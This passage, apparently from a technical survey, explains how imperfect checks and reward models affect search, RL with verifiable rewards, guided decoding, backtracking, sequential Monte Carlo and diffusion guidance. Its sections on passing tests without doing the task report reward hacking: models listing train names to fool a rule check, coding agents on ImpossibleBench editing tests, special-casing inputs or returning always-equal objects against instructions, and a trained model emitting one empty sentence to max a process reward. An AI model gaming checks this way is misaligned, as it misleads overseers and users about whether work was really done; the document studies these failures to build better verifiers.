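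In *Give Up to Get More*, Bae (2026) compared the effects of rejecting correct outputs and accepting wrong ones in a search over many problems at once. The search used a related model's earlier results to estimate roughly which problems were solvable and choose which to attempt next. On the hardest set, this raised the share of problems solved from 14% to 27% with an average of 16 attempts per problem. Most of the gain survived when the check rejected 20% of correct outputs, but it almost vanished when the check accepted 5% of wrong ones. Correct outputs are so rare on hard problems that a check with this 5% error rate accepts more wrong outputs than correct ones, and each wrong acceptance removes an unsolved problem from the search.

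Training is more sensitive to false negatives, because rejected outputs also change the model. Suppose first that the errors are random, so that every correct output earns an average reward of t and every wrong one an average of f. As long as t is greater than f, training still favours correct outputs, but the signal is noisier and is scaled down by a factor of t − f.

A program's errors usually follow a pattern. An answer key that accepts only fractions rejects every decimal, so training against it makes decimals rarer on all problems, which does little harm. A timeout that rejects a slow but correct method is worse, because training then steers the model away from that method, even on problems where nothing else works. If the check had been used only for search, a better check could later have found the rejected solution, but after training the model may hardly ever produce it.

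*Wrong the Same Way* describes a split in research results that roughly follows this distinction. In some experiments, training tolerated up to 20% noise in the verdicts, while in others, systematic errors delayed learning, stopped it early or made performance collapse.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can make false positives, the wrong outputs that a check accepts, more common. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that the average reward can then rise while true accuracy falls. It also proves that it may be impossible to tell whether this is happening even from the complete record of a training run, because accepted wrong outputs get the same reward as correct ones. Someone has to judge a sample of the outputs independently. The paper uses such audits to correct the training updates, which reduced reward hacking and raised accuracy in simple simulated decision problems.

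### Passing the test without doing the task

Models also produce outputs that pass the check without doing the task. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a general rule that explains the direction. A good answer would be that a train goes east if it carries a red car. Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name, which passes a check that only tests whether the answer gives every train the right direction. Other, less obvious answers looked like rules but referred to particular cars by their identifiers.

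To detect this, Helff and colleagues renamed all the trains and cars and ran the same answer again, which makes a list of names fail but doesn't affect a rule about red cars.

GPT-5-nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, solved 3% of the 250 hardest problems under the stricter check and gave a list on another 74%. The full GPT-5 solved 50% and almost never gave a list. A benchmark with the weaker check would therefore have ranked the small model above the full one, 77% to 50%. More computation per answer produced more shortcuts as well as more real solutions. Across all 1,000 problems, GPT-5 mini produced no lists at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high.

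Helff and colleagues conclude that these shortcuts are specific to models trained with verifiable rewards. Their survey of models only partly supports this. None of the models without such training took a shortcut, but neither did two OLMo models that had it, and how the GPT models were trained is partly a guess. The controlled experiment is better evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, one against each check. With the weaker check, the two scores separated after about 250 steps and were about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale by step 500. With the stricter check, there was almost no gap.

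Agents that write software have more ways to cheat, because they can often read the tests and sometimes edit them. To measure how often agents cheat, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench*, which changes the tests in existing benchmarks so that they contradict the written task. One version alters a single expected result, and another adds a test that conflicts with an existing one. The researchers told the agents to follow the written task and to stop and report any faulty test, so any agent that passed had broken its instructions.

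GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered result and 54% of those with conflicting tests. On LiveCodeBench, which has shorter, self-contained problems, it passed only 2.9% of the tasks with an altered result. Some agents rewrote the tests. Others wrote code that checked for the test input and returned the expected answer, or that changed its answer depending on how many times the test had called it. Some code returned an object that compares as equal to anything.

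These rates are for models from 2025 on tasks that could not be solved honestly, so they don't show how often the same agents cheat when an honest solution is possible. When only one result was altered, an agent might also have treated the test as a correction to the written task, despite instructions not to. That can't explain the 54%, because no ordinary program can pass two conflicting tests.

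Small changes to the set-up made a large difference:

| Change | Effect on passing impossible tasks |
|---|---|
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones (LiveCodeBench) | GPT-5 fell from 92% to 1% |
| A way to stop and ask for a human (SWE-bench) | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9%, o3 from 49% to 12%, Claude Opus 4.1 much less |
| Several submissions with feedback instead of one (SWE-bench) | The average over all models rose from 33% to 38% |
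| Hidden tests (SWE-bench) | Fell to almost zero, but agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks |

Making the tests read-only stopped agents from rewriting them and kept more of the ordinary performance, but it didn't stop other kinds of cheating. Zhong and colleagues also had language models check the transcripts, which caught 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench, where the changes were more complicated.

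Later tests suggest the behaviour has persisted. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says a model cheats when it goes outside the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules forbid. All five leading models in its cybersecurity tests did so at least sometimes, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The institute treats the cheating rates it measured as lower bounds because the automated monitor that reads the transcripts can miss cases.

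Some cheating produces a correct output. NIST, the US standards agency, describes "solution contamination", in which an agent solves a test task with information that it would not have in real use. If an agent finds the published fix for a bug and copies it, the code is correct and the tests should accept it. But the result is a false positive if the test is meant to measure whether the agent can fix bugs by itself, and training on it rewards the agent for looking up answers.

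### A valid proof of the wrong statement

A proof checker closes nearly all of these gaps, but only for the formal statement it receives, which may differ from what the mathematician intended.

The twin prime conjecture shows how small the difference can be. The conjecture is that for every number N there is a prime p such that "p is greater than N and p + 2 is prime". Suppose someone replaces the quoted part with "if p is greater than N, then p + 2 is prime". Then p = 3 satisfies the statement for every N, because 5 is prime. Lean would accept a valid proof of one or two lines, but the proof would not establish whether there are infinitely many twin primes.

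Contradictory assumptions have the same effect. If a theorem assumes a number that is both positive and less than −1, any conclusion follows. A wrong definition earlier in the file can also change what a correct-looking theorem means.

If a formal statement mistranslates the intended question, every proof the checker accepts for that statement fails to settle the question, so the ceiling for that problem is zero. Search makes the mistake more likely to matter, because an accidentally trivial statement is much easier to prove than the intended one. The risk is greatest when the same model writes both the statement and the proof, and the search keeps whatever passes. Sampling many translations of a hard conjecture and trying to prove each one will tend to select the translations that made it easy.

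The practical defence is for a person to settle and read the formal statement and the definitions it uses before the search begins. This is usually far less work than reading the proof, but it still relies on human judgement, which a program can't certify.

### Repairing a check

A developer who finds a gap in a programmed check can usually close it. Adding a test with decimals to the positive-numbers task makes the faulty program fail from then on, and the developer can see exactly what changed. A reward model is harder to fix reliably, because retraining it on a bad answer that it scored too highly may not correct the scores of similar answers and can change the scores of others.

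Developers can also look for gaps before a model finds them. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) borrows fuzzing from software security, where engineers feed a program many odd inputs to see what breaks. The paper applies this to checks by feeding them deliberately wrong answers, and any that pass reveal a bug. It gives two typical faults: running only the tests that the model can see, and accepting a printed message as evidence that the code works.

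A check can still be incomplete after one gap is fixed. The renaming test of Helff and colleagues rejects lists of names, but it would accept an answer that described each eastbound train by its exact combination of colours and lengths, which isn't a general rule either. Further search or training against the repaired check may find such answers. Fuzzing is also limited, because it finds only the kinds of wrong answer that someone thought to generate.

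Until someone finds the gap in an incomplete check, its false positives can do as much harm as a reward model's, because the formula for the ceiling depends only on t and f, not on where they come from. A team may also be less careful with code that has passed its tests than with code that a neural network rated highly.

For some tasks, writing better rules isn't enough. A program can check that a reply has fewer than 100 words or mentions a certain product, but a reply can pass both checks and still be useless. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes earlier attempts to fix this by adding a learned reward model, or a language model that judges whether the reply does what the user meant. Both need extra memory and computing during training, and both bring back the errors of learned rewards.

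## What changes when the score guides every step of the output?

Most of the searches described so far generate a complete output and then score it. Scoring during generation could save much of that work, because a search could abandon a bad proof at step 2 instead of writing all 20 steps. But most checks can judge only a finished output. Half a program fails its tests even if the finished program would pass. Lean can confirm that the first ten steps of a proof are valid, but those steps may not lead to a complete proof. To guide generation, a search therefore has to estimate how an unfinished output will turn out. The estimate usually comes from a neural network, even when the final reward is exact.

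### The ideal rule for choosing the next token

We first assume that the estimate is perfect. Steering gives each finished output y a weight w(y). In the tilted distribution, w(y) = exp(r(y)/β). For a pass-or-fail check with the strongest possible steering, w(y) is 1 if y passes and 0 if it fails. The target distribution is q*(y) = p(y) · w(y) / Z.

For an unfinished output s, let V(s) be the average weight of the result if the base model completes s. With a pass-or-fail check, V(s) is the chance that the result passes, which is the value function from the first section. Adding up q* over every output that begins with s gives p(s) · V(s) / Z. The target probability of token t after s is the total for s followed by t, divided by the total for s:

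q*(t | s) = p(t | s) · V(st) / V(s).

V(s) is the same for every candidate token, so the ideal rule is to multiply each next-token probability by the value of the text with that token added, then rescale the results to add up to one. Z cancels, and sampling one token at a time this way draws exactly from the tilted distribution.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three letters. The base model writes a, b or c with equal probability at each step, and the check accepts a text only if it contains no c. With k letters left to write, V is (2/3)ᵏ if the text so far contains no c, and 0 otherwise. The ideal rule therefore never writes c, and chooses a or b with equal probability. For a text of 100 letters, sampling whole texts from the base model until one passes would take about 4 × 10¹⁷ attempts on average, while the ideal rule writes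 an acceptable text on the first attempt.

For a real task, computing V is usually infeasible because it is an average over every possible continuation. Developers instead estimate V with a network trained on sampled completions, like some of the process reward models in the first section. These estimates are least reliable where guidance would help most. If the base model can finish a partial proof only once in 10,000 attempts, a hundred attempts will almost certainly all fail, so the proof will look as hopeless in the training data as one that contains a mistake.

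### Reward models that score fragments

A cheaper option is to reuse an ordinary reward model. ARGS, which Khanov, Burapacheep and Li published in 2024, gives each candidate token t the score

log p(t | s) + λ · r(st),

where λ sets the strength of the guidance. It then picks the token with the highest score, or samples in proportion to p(t | s) · exp(λ · r(st)). The reward model r learned from comparisons of complete texts, but here it has to score fragments.

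*A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model trained on comparisons of complete texts may give fragments any scores, because the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the scores of the complete texts. A model that scores every fragment zero can have the same loss as one that scores fragments sensibly. If ARGS used the zero-scoring model, it would not guide the base model until the last token.

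The theorem shows that the training doesn't determine the scores of fragments. In practice those scores aren't useless, since the network processes fragments and complete texts with the same weights, and ARGS did improve on unguided sampling. But Rashid and colleagues did better with a reward model trained on fragments. For each pair of texts, they cut both at the same length and labelled the beginning of the preferred text as the better one. They call the resulting method PARGS. A separate reward model, trained on complete texts, scored the outputs on three tasks:

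| Method | Summaries | Dialogue | General instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| Controlled decoding | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |

Each average covers only 100 outputs, so the smaller differences may be chance. Best-of-10, which doesn't need to score fragments, won clearly on dialogue and general instructions, and it also won there when GPT-4 judged the outputs, but it has to generate nine extra outputs. Guidance with a small reward model added only about half the computation of ordinary generation in the dialogue experiment, but it added more than four times the computation of ordinary generation in the summary experiment, where the base model was also small.

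Controlled decoding (Mudgal et al., 2024) comes closer to the ideal rule. It trains a network to predict the average reward the text would get if the base model finished it. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu et al., 2025) shows that this can still rank beginnings badly. Suppose one beginning leads half the time to the best answer, with reward 6, and half the time to a terrible one, with reward −6. Another always leads to a decent answer with reward 4. The average rewards are 0 and 4, so controlled decoding prefers the second beginning, which can't lead to the best answer.

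The problem arises because controlled decoding averages r, while the tilted distribution requires the average of exp(r/β). They instead blame the average's dependence on the base model, but the V in the ideal rule depends on the base model too. With β = 1, the average of exp(r/β) is about 202 for the first beginning and 55 for the second. If the base model is equally likely to write either, the ideal rule chooses the first 79% of the time, while controlled decoding with λ = 1 chooses it 2% of the time. For a pass-or-fail reward with the strongest steering, the weight is the reward itself, so this problem disappears.

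The 2025 paper's own remedy is to score each beginning by its best possible ending, which gives 6 and 4. A search can follow these scores greedily, but the network has to learn about endings that the base model may rarely write. The paper also redesigns the network to score every possible next token in one pass, instead of running once per candidate. This cut the average time to write a summary from 19.4 seconds to 3.

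### How small errors add up

Even a network trained on fragments will be slightly wrong, and generation uses its estimates hundreds or thousands of times. Rohatgi and colleagues show the effect of such errors by adding one to the three-letter example. If the estimate is 10% too high whenever the latest letter is a, and otherwise exact, the rule chooses a with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%, at each step instead of 50%.

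In a text of 100 letters, the faulty rule produces 52.4 a's on average instead of 50, with a standard deviation of 5. Someone guessing from one text whether it came from the ideal rule or the faulty one could be right only about 59% of the time. In a text of 10,000 letters, the averages are 5,238 and 5,000, but the standard deviation is only 50. The gap is now nearly five standard deviations, and the guess could be right 99% of the time. The two distributions barely overlap, although the error at each step hasn't changed.

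All of these texts still pass the check, because the faulty estimate is also zero after a c. The only error is in how often each text appears. This is harmless if someone needs a single valid proof, but it matters when the outputs should be varied, as with test cases for a program, or should stay close to what the base model would naturally write.

Other errors in the estimate lower the reward, as a second example from the same paper shows. The base model writes 0s and 1s with equal probability, and the reward is the fraction of 1s. With β set to 1 divided by the length, the target distribution writes 1 with probability e/(1 + e), about 73%. If the estimated value of a text is always the true value of that text without its last digit, both candidates for the next digit get the same estimate and the guidance has no effect. The average reward is then 0.50 instead of 0.73 at any text length,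 even though the estimate is never wrong by more than a factor of 1.9.

Rohatgi and colleagues also identify a kind of error that doesn't build up as texts get longer. The true value of a text equals the average of the values one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. If an estimate satisfies this rule everywhere, it is the exact value function for some other reward, and guidance with it samples that reward's tilted distribution. The result is then only as wrong as that other reward. The faulty estimates in both examples violate the rule, and ordinary training on recorded rewards doesn't enforce it. This may explain earlier findings that value functions that satisfy the rule by construction guide generation better.

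### Beam search discards good solutions

When only the best answer matters, many systems use beam search. At each step, it extends each of a fixed number of partial solutions in several ways, scores all the candidates, and keeps only the best. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared the coverage of beam search with that of plain repeated sampling on the word problems of GSM8K and MATH, using two 7-billion-parameter models. Both methods were given the same number of finished solutions.

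A value model guided one set of searches, and a process reward model that judges whether each step is correct guided the other. These are the differences in coverage between beam search and plain sampling on MATH, in percentage points, for the model DeepSeekMath:

| Problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
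|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, after training on levels 1–4 only | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

In every row, beam search did better with a single solution and worse with 32. With 32 solutions, it lost by far more on the hard problems than on the easiest ones, although guidance is supposed to be most useful when correct solutions are rare. The comparison gave beam search an advantage, because it generated eight candidates for each partial solution it kept and so did more work per finished solution.

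To find the cause, Yu and colleagues had the generator finish each candidate from the searches guided by the value model several times, and counted a candidate as valid if any of these completions reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of failed searches, beam search had valid candidates at some step and discarded all of them. In the rest, there was a step at which the generator produced no valid candidate.

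Best-of-n with a learned reward fails in much the same way, but in beam search the failure can happen at every step, and later steps can't recover discarded candidates. If a search keeps at least one valid candidate 95% of the time at each step, it still has one after ten steps only 60% of the time. Plain sampling never discards anything, so its coverage keeps rising with more samples. That advantage may matter less if a fallible score or a vote determines the final choice.

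Yu and colleagues tried choosing candidates at random, giving those with higher scores a better chance of being kept. This raised the share of steps that kept a valid candidate by 1.6 to 11.8 percentage points, depending on the problems and the amount of randomness, and helped most on unfamiliar problems. They also tried finishing each candidate once and having the same value model score the complete solution. Using only that score raised the same share by 1.7 to 6.0 points compared with using the fragment's score, so the model was probably better at judging complete solutions than fragments. They measured both changes only at the selection step, not by how many problems the search solved. They also didn't test larger value models or ones trained on more data, which might make fewer mistakes.

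Beam search can fail even when its value estimates are exact. Rohatgi and colleagues construct an example, shown here for a text of 20 random binary digits. If the first digit is 1, the reward is always 0.002. If it is 0, the reward is 1 when the last ten digits are all 0, and 0 otherwise. The last ten digits are all 0 in about one text in a thousand, so starting with 0 has a value of about 0.001, about half that of starting with 1. Beam search keeps the candidates with the highest values. Unless it keeps more than 512, by the tenth digit it has discarded every text that starts with 0, and it ends with a reward of 0.002. The ideal sampling rule starts with 0 about a third of the time and then uses the values to reach the full reward of 1, so its average reward is about a third.

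### Correct steps that don't solve the problem

A process reward model that only predicts whether each step is correct can also give high scores to a solution that makes no progress. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a beam search that kept expanding a recurrence formula, correctly each time, and never reached the argument about prime numbers that the problem needed. Adding an estimate of the final outcome to the step scores solved that problem. But in another case the estimates favoured a wrong answer, and guided sampling did worse than the base model alone.

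Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested process reward models harder by using them for training. A 1.5-billion-parameter language model practised on AIME 2024 problems with the process reward as its only reward. In their summary, the process reward rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%. The two reward models they used led to quite different failures.

The first, a Skywork model, predicts the chance of success after each step, and the reward was its prediction after the last one. The reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. The trained model wrote elaborate but flawed solutions. To see how much of the gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had the solutions to a new set of problems reworded without changing the mathematics. This lowered the average reward from 0.64 to 0.47. The untrained model's average was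 0.25, so 43% of the gain depended on wording. The rest isn't necessarily better reasoning, since accuracy hardly improved.

The second, from the Qwen family, identifies the first wrong step, and the reward was the lowest score it gave to any step. Within 100 training steps the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The model being trained had learned to answer every problem with the single sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains no mistake and so received no low step score.

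The paper shows that a high process reward can come with almost no correct answers. A better reward might not have raised accuracy much, since these problems were very hard for such a small model, and the paper has no comparison run with exact rewards to test this. In the paper's other tests, the reward models often missed errors inserted on purpose, and short meaningless additions could greatly raise the score that the smallest reward model gave a wrong solution.

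A pass-or-fail check on the final answer would have given the one-sentence reply a reward of zero. In a search, running such a check on every finished output stops a bad guide from causing wrong answers, as in the generate-rank-verify method described earlier. But the check doesn't correct the distribution of outputs or recover a good partial solution that the search discarded. Two other methods address those problems.

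### Backtracking

Rohatgi and colleagues' method, VGB (value-guided sampling with backtracking), can erase tokens as well as add them. Write V̂ for the learned estimate of V. From an unfinished text s, the method assigns a weight to each possible move:

- adding token t has weight p(t | s) · V̂(st), as in the ideal rule
- erasing the last token of s has weight V̂(s).

The algorithm picks a move at random in proportion to the weights. The analysed version also stays put half the time, for technical reasons. When the text reaches its full length, the exact reward w(y) replaces the estimate, and the only possible move is to erase the last token.

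In the three-letter example with the 10% error, the chances well before the end of the text are:

| Last letter | Add a | Add b | Erase |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 26.8% | 24.4% | 48.8% |
| a | 25.6% | 23.3% | 51.2% |

The faulty estimate still makes the method add *a* too often, but it also makes the method erase an *a* more often than a *b*, and in the long run the two effects cancel. The estimate that is one step late also becomes useful, because it shows whether the previous digit was good and the method can go back and change it. It still can't help choose the next digit.

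In the long run, the method moves from a text s to the same text with one more token, st, as often as it moves back, at a rate proportional to p(st) · V̂(st). A finished output y is connected only to the text without its last token, so the method visits y at a rate proportional to p(y) · w(y), which is the tilted distribution. The errors cancel because this formula doesn't include the estimates for unfinished texts. Those estimates affect how long the method takes to get from one finished output to another, but not how often it visits each one in the long run.

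With exact values, the weights for adding a token sum to V(s), which is also the weight for erasing one, so the text is equally likely to grow or shrink at each move. A random walk like this takes about H² moves to reach length H, or about 10,000 moves for 100 tokens and a million for 1,000, while ordinary generation needs one move per token. Treating a whole sentence or reasoning step as one move makes H much smaller. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if V̂ is always within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value and the final reward is exact, the number of moves needed grows at most as H² · (1 + ε)⁴, ignoring logarithms. The method may then stop at an unfinished text and have to run again, which brings the total to about H³. A small change to the algorithm reduces this to H².

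Without an exact final reward, the method can't correct the last estimate, and its outputs may not approach the target distribution. Rohatgi and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for this case. They show that most outputs that are likely under the target keep a reasonable share of their target probability, and that this share shrinks only in proportion to the output's length. The guarantee requires the estimates to be accurate only on average over the target distribution.

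The experiments with VGB are small. With a trained value function in the three-letter task, VGB came closer to the target than token-by-token guidance, and its advantage grew with length. In another experiment, a model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for a Python function. The lengths of VGB's test cases matched the target better, with an error of 70 compared with 92, but two other measures showed no clear difference. These experiments used a faster version of VGB that stops at the first finished output. The theorem doesn't cover this version, and stopping there can bias the result.

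A third test had the same model write sentences without the letter "e". A program can check this rule on unfinished text, so no value network is needed. The usual method blocks every token that contains an "e". All its sentences obey the rule, but it may begin a phrase that has no good ending without an "e". VGB can go back and start the phrase differently. Over a wide range of settings, GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's sentences as more coherent than those from blocking.

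Later papers apply the same idea to other generators. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) adapts it to models that fill in hidden positions of a text instead of writing from left to right. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) extends it to images and planning. It also proves, under certain assumptions, that an exact final reward preserves the target despite errors in the guide, but notes that these errors can slow the method.

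### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo reaches the same target without erasing anything. It generates many partial outputs in parallel and repeats three steps:

1. The base model adds a token, or a whole reasoning step, to each partial output.
2. The program multiplies the weight of each one by V̂(new text) / V̂(old text).
3. If the weights have become very unequal, the program draws a new set of partial outputs at random in proportion to the weights, and makes the weights equal again. Promising outputs are copied and poor ones tend to disappear.

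At the last token, the exact reward w(y) replaces V̂. Without step 3, the total weight of an output with H tokens is

V̂(y₁)/V̂(start) × V̂(y₁y₂)/V̂(y₁) × … × w(y)/V̂(y₁…y_{H−1}) = w(y)/V̂(start).

Every estimate except the first appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so it cancels. The first is the same for all outputs, so it makes no difference. Each output comes from the base model with probability p(y) and has a weight proportional to w(y), as the tilted distribution requires. Step 3 keeps this true on average, because an output with twice the weight gets twice as many copies.

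Suppose a program is following four partial solutions, each with an estimated success chance of 0.2. After one more step the estimates are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Dividing each new estimate by the old one gives weights of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Drawing four new solutions in proportion to these weights gives, on average, two copies of the first, one of the second, and half a copy each of the third and fourth. Suppose the fourth was in fact as good as the first, and the next estimate corrects the mistake. The correction multiplies the fourth solution's weight by four, so its average of half a copy counts for as much as the two copies of the first. With only four partial solutions, the fourth will often have disappeared before the correction. With 4,000, a similar mistake would leave many copies to recover. Beam search that kept the best two would discard the fourth solution every time.

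*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that weighted samples of this kind approach the target as their number grows, but are biased for any finite number. If the guide is poor, most of the surviving outputs may be copies of a few early ones, and the program needs many more samples to represent the target well. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that these methods lack the kind of guarantee that VGB has for a limited amount of computing, and they leave open whether one exists. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (2026) connects VGB mathematically to a variant of sequential Monte Carlo.

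The cancellation also depends on how the program uses the scores. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) defines the target with a score for complete texts and uses a separate score for unfinished ones only to guide the search. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) describes a common alternative that multiplies the weight at each step by the score of a process reward model, without dividing by the previous score. The scores then become part of the target instead of cancelling. A solution with 20 steps that each score 0.95 gets a weight of 0.36, while one with ten such steps gets 0.60, so this rule favours short solutions even if both are correct. An exact check at the end would remove wrong answers without correcting this bias.

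### What the guide must not do

Both repairs need a guide that never rules out a good output. If V̂ is zero for the beginning of a correct solution, VGB never moves there and sequential Monte Carlo gives it no copies, so more computing doesn't help. Such an error can look tiny during training. In an example from Rohatgi and colleagues, only one sequence of 40 binary digits is correct. The true value of any beginning up to 20 digits long is at most one in a million, so an estimate of zero is almost perfect by the usual measure of absolute error. But it gives no help until the search finds the correct first 21 digits by chance, out of about two million combinations.

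Replacing each zero with a small positive number makes the correct output reachable again, but the search can still take extremely long because the guide doesn't show where to look. The guarantee for VGB therefore requires a limit on the ratio between the estimate and the true value, rather than on the difference. If the true value is one in a million, an estimate of two in a million is wrong by a factor of two, while an estimate of zero is wrong by an unlimited factor.

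Errors in the guide make sampling less efficient but don't change the target distribution, provided the guide gives every good beginning a positive value and there are enough samples or moves. Errors in the final reward do change the target, because the reward defines it. If that reward comes from a learned model, both methods will accurately sample a distribution that favours outputs the model overrates. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared training with step-by-step guidance on mathematics, human values and tutoring. Guidance helped most where a program could check the result, while training helped more with the noisier, subjective goals.

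## What happens when image generators follow a reward's gradient?

An image is a grid of numbers that can change by tiny amounts. If the reward is a smooth function of those numbers, a program can compute its gradient, the direction of change that raises the reward fastest, and push the image that way during generation. Ordinary language models don't allow this kind of steering because they choose between separate tokens, so a search has to try some and compare their scores.

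Most of these generators are diffusion models. To train one, developers add random noise to real pictures and teach a network to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it gradually, often over 30 to 100 steps. Many models work on a compressed version of the picture, and a decoder turns it into pixels at the end.

### The guided update

x_t is the unfinished image at time t, which runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished). Ideally, the model would add the gradient of log V(x_t), suitably scaled, to its own denoising direction, where V(x_t) is the average of exp(r/β) over all the images the base model could still make from x_t. This resembles the ideal rule for tokens, and as with text, V is infeasible to compute.

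Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization*, describe the usual shortcut. A diffusion model can predict the clean image from the noisy one at any step. Call this prediction x̂(x_t). Guidance methods score the prediction and use exp(r(x̂(x_t))/β) in place of V(x_t). *RadAG* (2026) writes the resulting update as

x_next = x_t + Δt · v(x_t) + λ_t · ∇r( x̂(x_t) ),

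where v is the base model's denoising direction, Δt is the length of the step and λ_t is the strength of the guidance. The gradient ∇ is with respect to x_t, so at every step the program has to compute backwards through the reward model, the decoder and the whole generator.

The prediction x̂ estimates the average of all the clean pictures that could still result. Early in generation, that average looks like none of them. If the fox could still end up on the left or the right, for example, the average contains two faint foxes. A reward model trained only on finished pictures may give a meaningless score and gradient for such an average.

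Even a perfect reward function can give the wrong answer here, because the reward for an average of possible images is not the same as the average of their rewards. For example, a region may be going to end up either black or white, with the reward given for strong contrast with a grey background. Every finished picture would score well, but the predicted region is grey and scores zero. Both errors shrink as the noise disappears, but by then the early steps have already settled much of the composition.

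### Why gradients find flaws that sampling misses

*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) compares reward hacking to adversarial attacks, in which tiny changes to a picture greatly alter a classifier's output without meaningfully changing what the picture shows. An attacker usually finds these changes by following the classifier's gradient, just as guidance follows a reward model's gradient.

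Following a reward model's gradient can raise the score far more than trying random changes. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers. Suppose the reward model has a slight, meaningless sensitivity to each of them, equally strong everywhere but positive for some and negative for others. If every number changes by the same tiny amount in the direction the gradient gives, all 786,432 effects add up. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical change in score is smaller by a factor of √786,432, or about 887. The gradient therefore raises the score by about 887 standard deviations of the random changes, while the best of a million random attempts would raise it by about five.

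Real guidance is less extreme, because the gradient passes through the generator and later denoising steps can remove some of the meaningless pattern. But *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation* (2025) warns that optimising either pixels or the compressed image is prone to raising the reward with visually meaningless noise. Earlier studies cited in the sharpness paper found that guidance by an easily fooled classifier made pictures worse, and that training the classifier to resist adversarial attacks reduced the problem.

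Some methods, such as direct noise optimisation (DNO), follow the gradient for longer. DNO generates a picture, computes how its score depends on the random noise that produced it, adjusts the noise to raise the score, and repeats. It can reach high-scoring pictures that best-of-n would almost never draw. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (Tang et al., 2025), which introduced the method, reports that a naive version sometimes produces high-scoring pictures outside the base model's normal range.

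*MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) ran DNO for 50 rounds per picture on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a small, older model. When the reward was a learned aesthetic score and the prompt asked for a fly, the resulting picture scored highly but contained no fly. With more rounds, the pictures kept drifting further from the base model's. A version that penalised this drift got lower aesthetic scores, yet people preferred its pictures in 80.3% of comparisons. On the larger SDXL model, with a different reward, people preferred the penalised version in only 55.75% of comparisons, so the damage from DNO varies a lot.

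One of these failures came from a reward that a program can compute exactly, not a learned one. When Zhai and colleagues rewarded darkness, DNO produced almost completely black pictures and left out the white cat in the prompt. The score measured darkness correctly, but it was a poor measure of what the user wanted.

### When the reward is a measurement

According to *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025), diffusion posterior sampling, the method behind the update above, was originally designed for tasks such as sharpening blurred photographs. Applying it to a general reward only requires replacing one gradient with another.

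In the original tasks, the reward comes from data. Let y be the blurred photograph and A(x) the result of applying the same blur to a candidate picture x. If the camera adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation s, the reward is

r(x) = −‖y − A(x)‖² / (2s²),

the negative squared difference between the two blurred pictures, scaled by the noise. For filling in a missing region, A simply keeps the known pixels.

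This reward isn't learned, so it has no hidden biases to exploit as long as A describes the camera correctly. Its maximum is zero, reached when applying A to the candidate reproduces the photograph exactly. The right amount of steering is β = 1, because by Bayes' rule the tilted distribution is then the distribution of sharp pictures given the photograph. There is no such reason to prefer a particular β for an aesthetic score.

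A measurement can't recover details that the blur destroyed, so the base model fills them in. The number on a sharpened licence plate can therefore fit the blurred photograph perfectly and still be wrong.

### Guidance can overshoot a correct reward

Guidance can be wrong even when the reward is correct. *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) proves this for cases simple enough to solve exactly. Suppose the picture is a single number x, the base model draws it from a standard normal distribution, and the reward is −(x − 3)². This is the measurement reward for an observed value of 3 with a noise variance of one half.

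| | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 1 |
| Tilted distribution, β = 1 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Guidance with the shortcut | 3.23 | 0.14 |

The guided outputs go past 3, the value with the highest reward, and vary too little. This happens because the shortcut treats the prediction as certain and pushes at full strength from the start. The ideal rule pushes gently early in generation because the result is still very uncertain.

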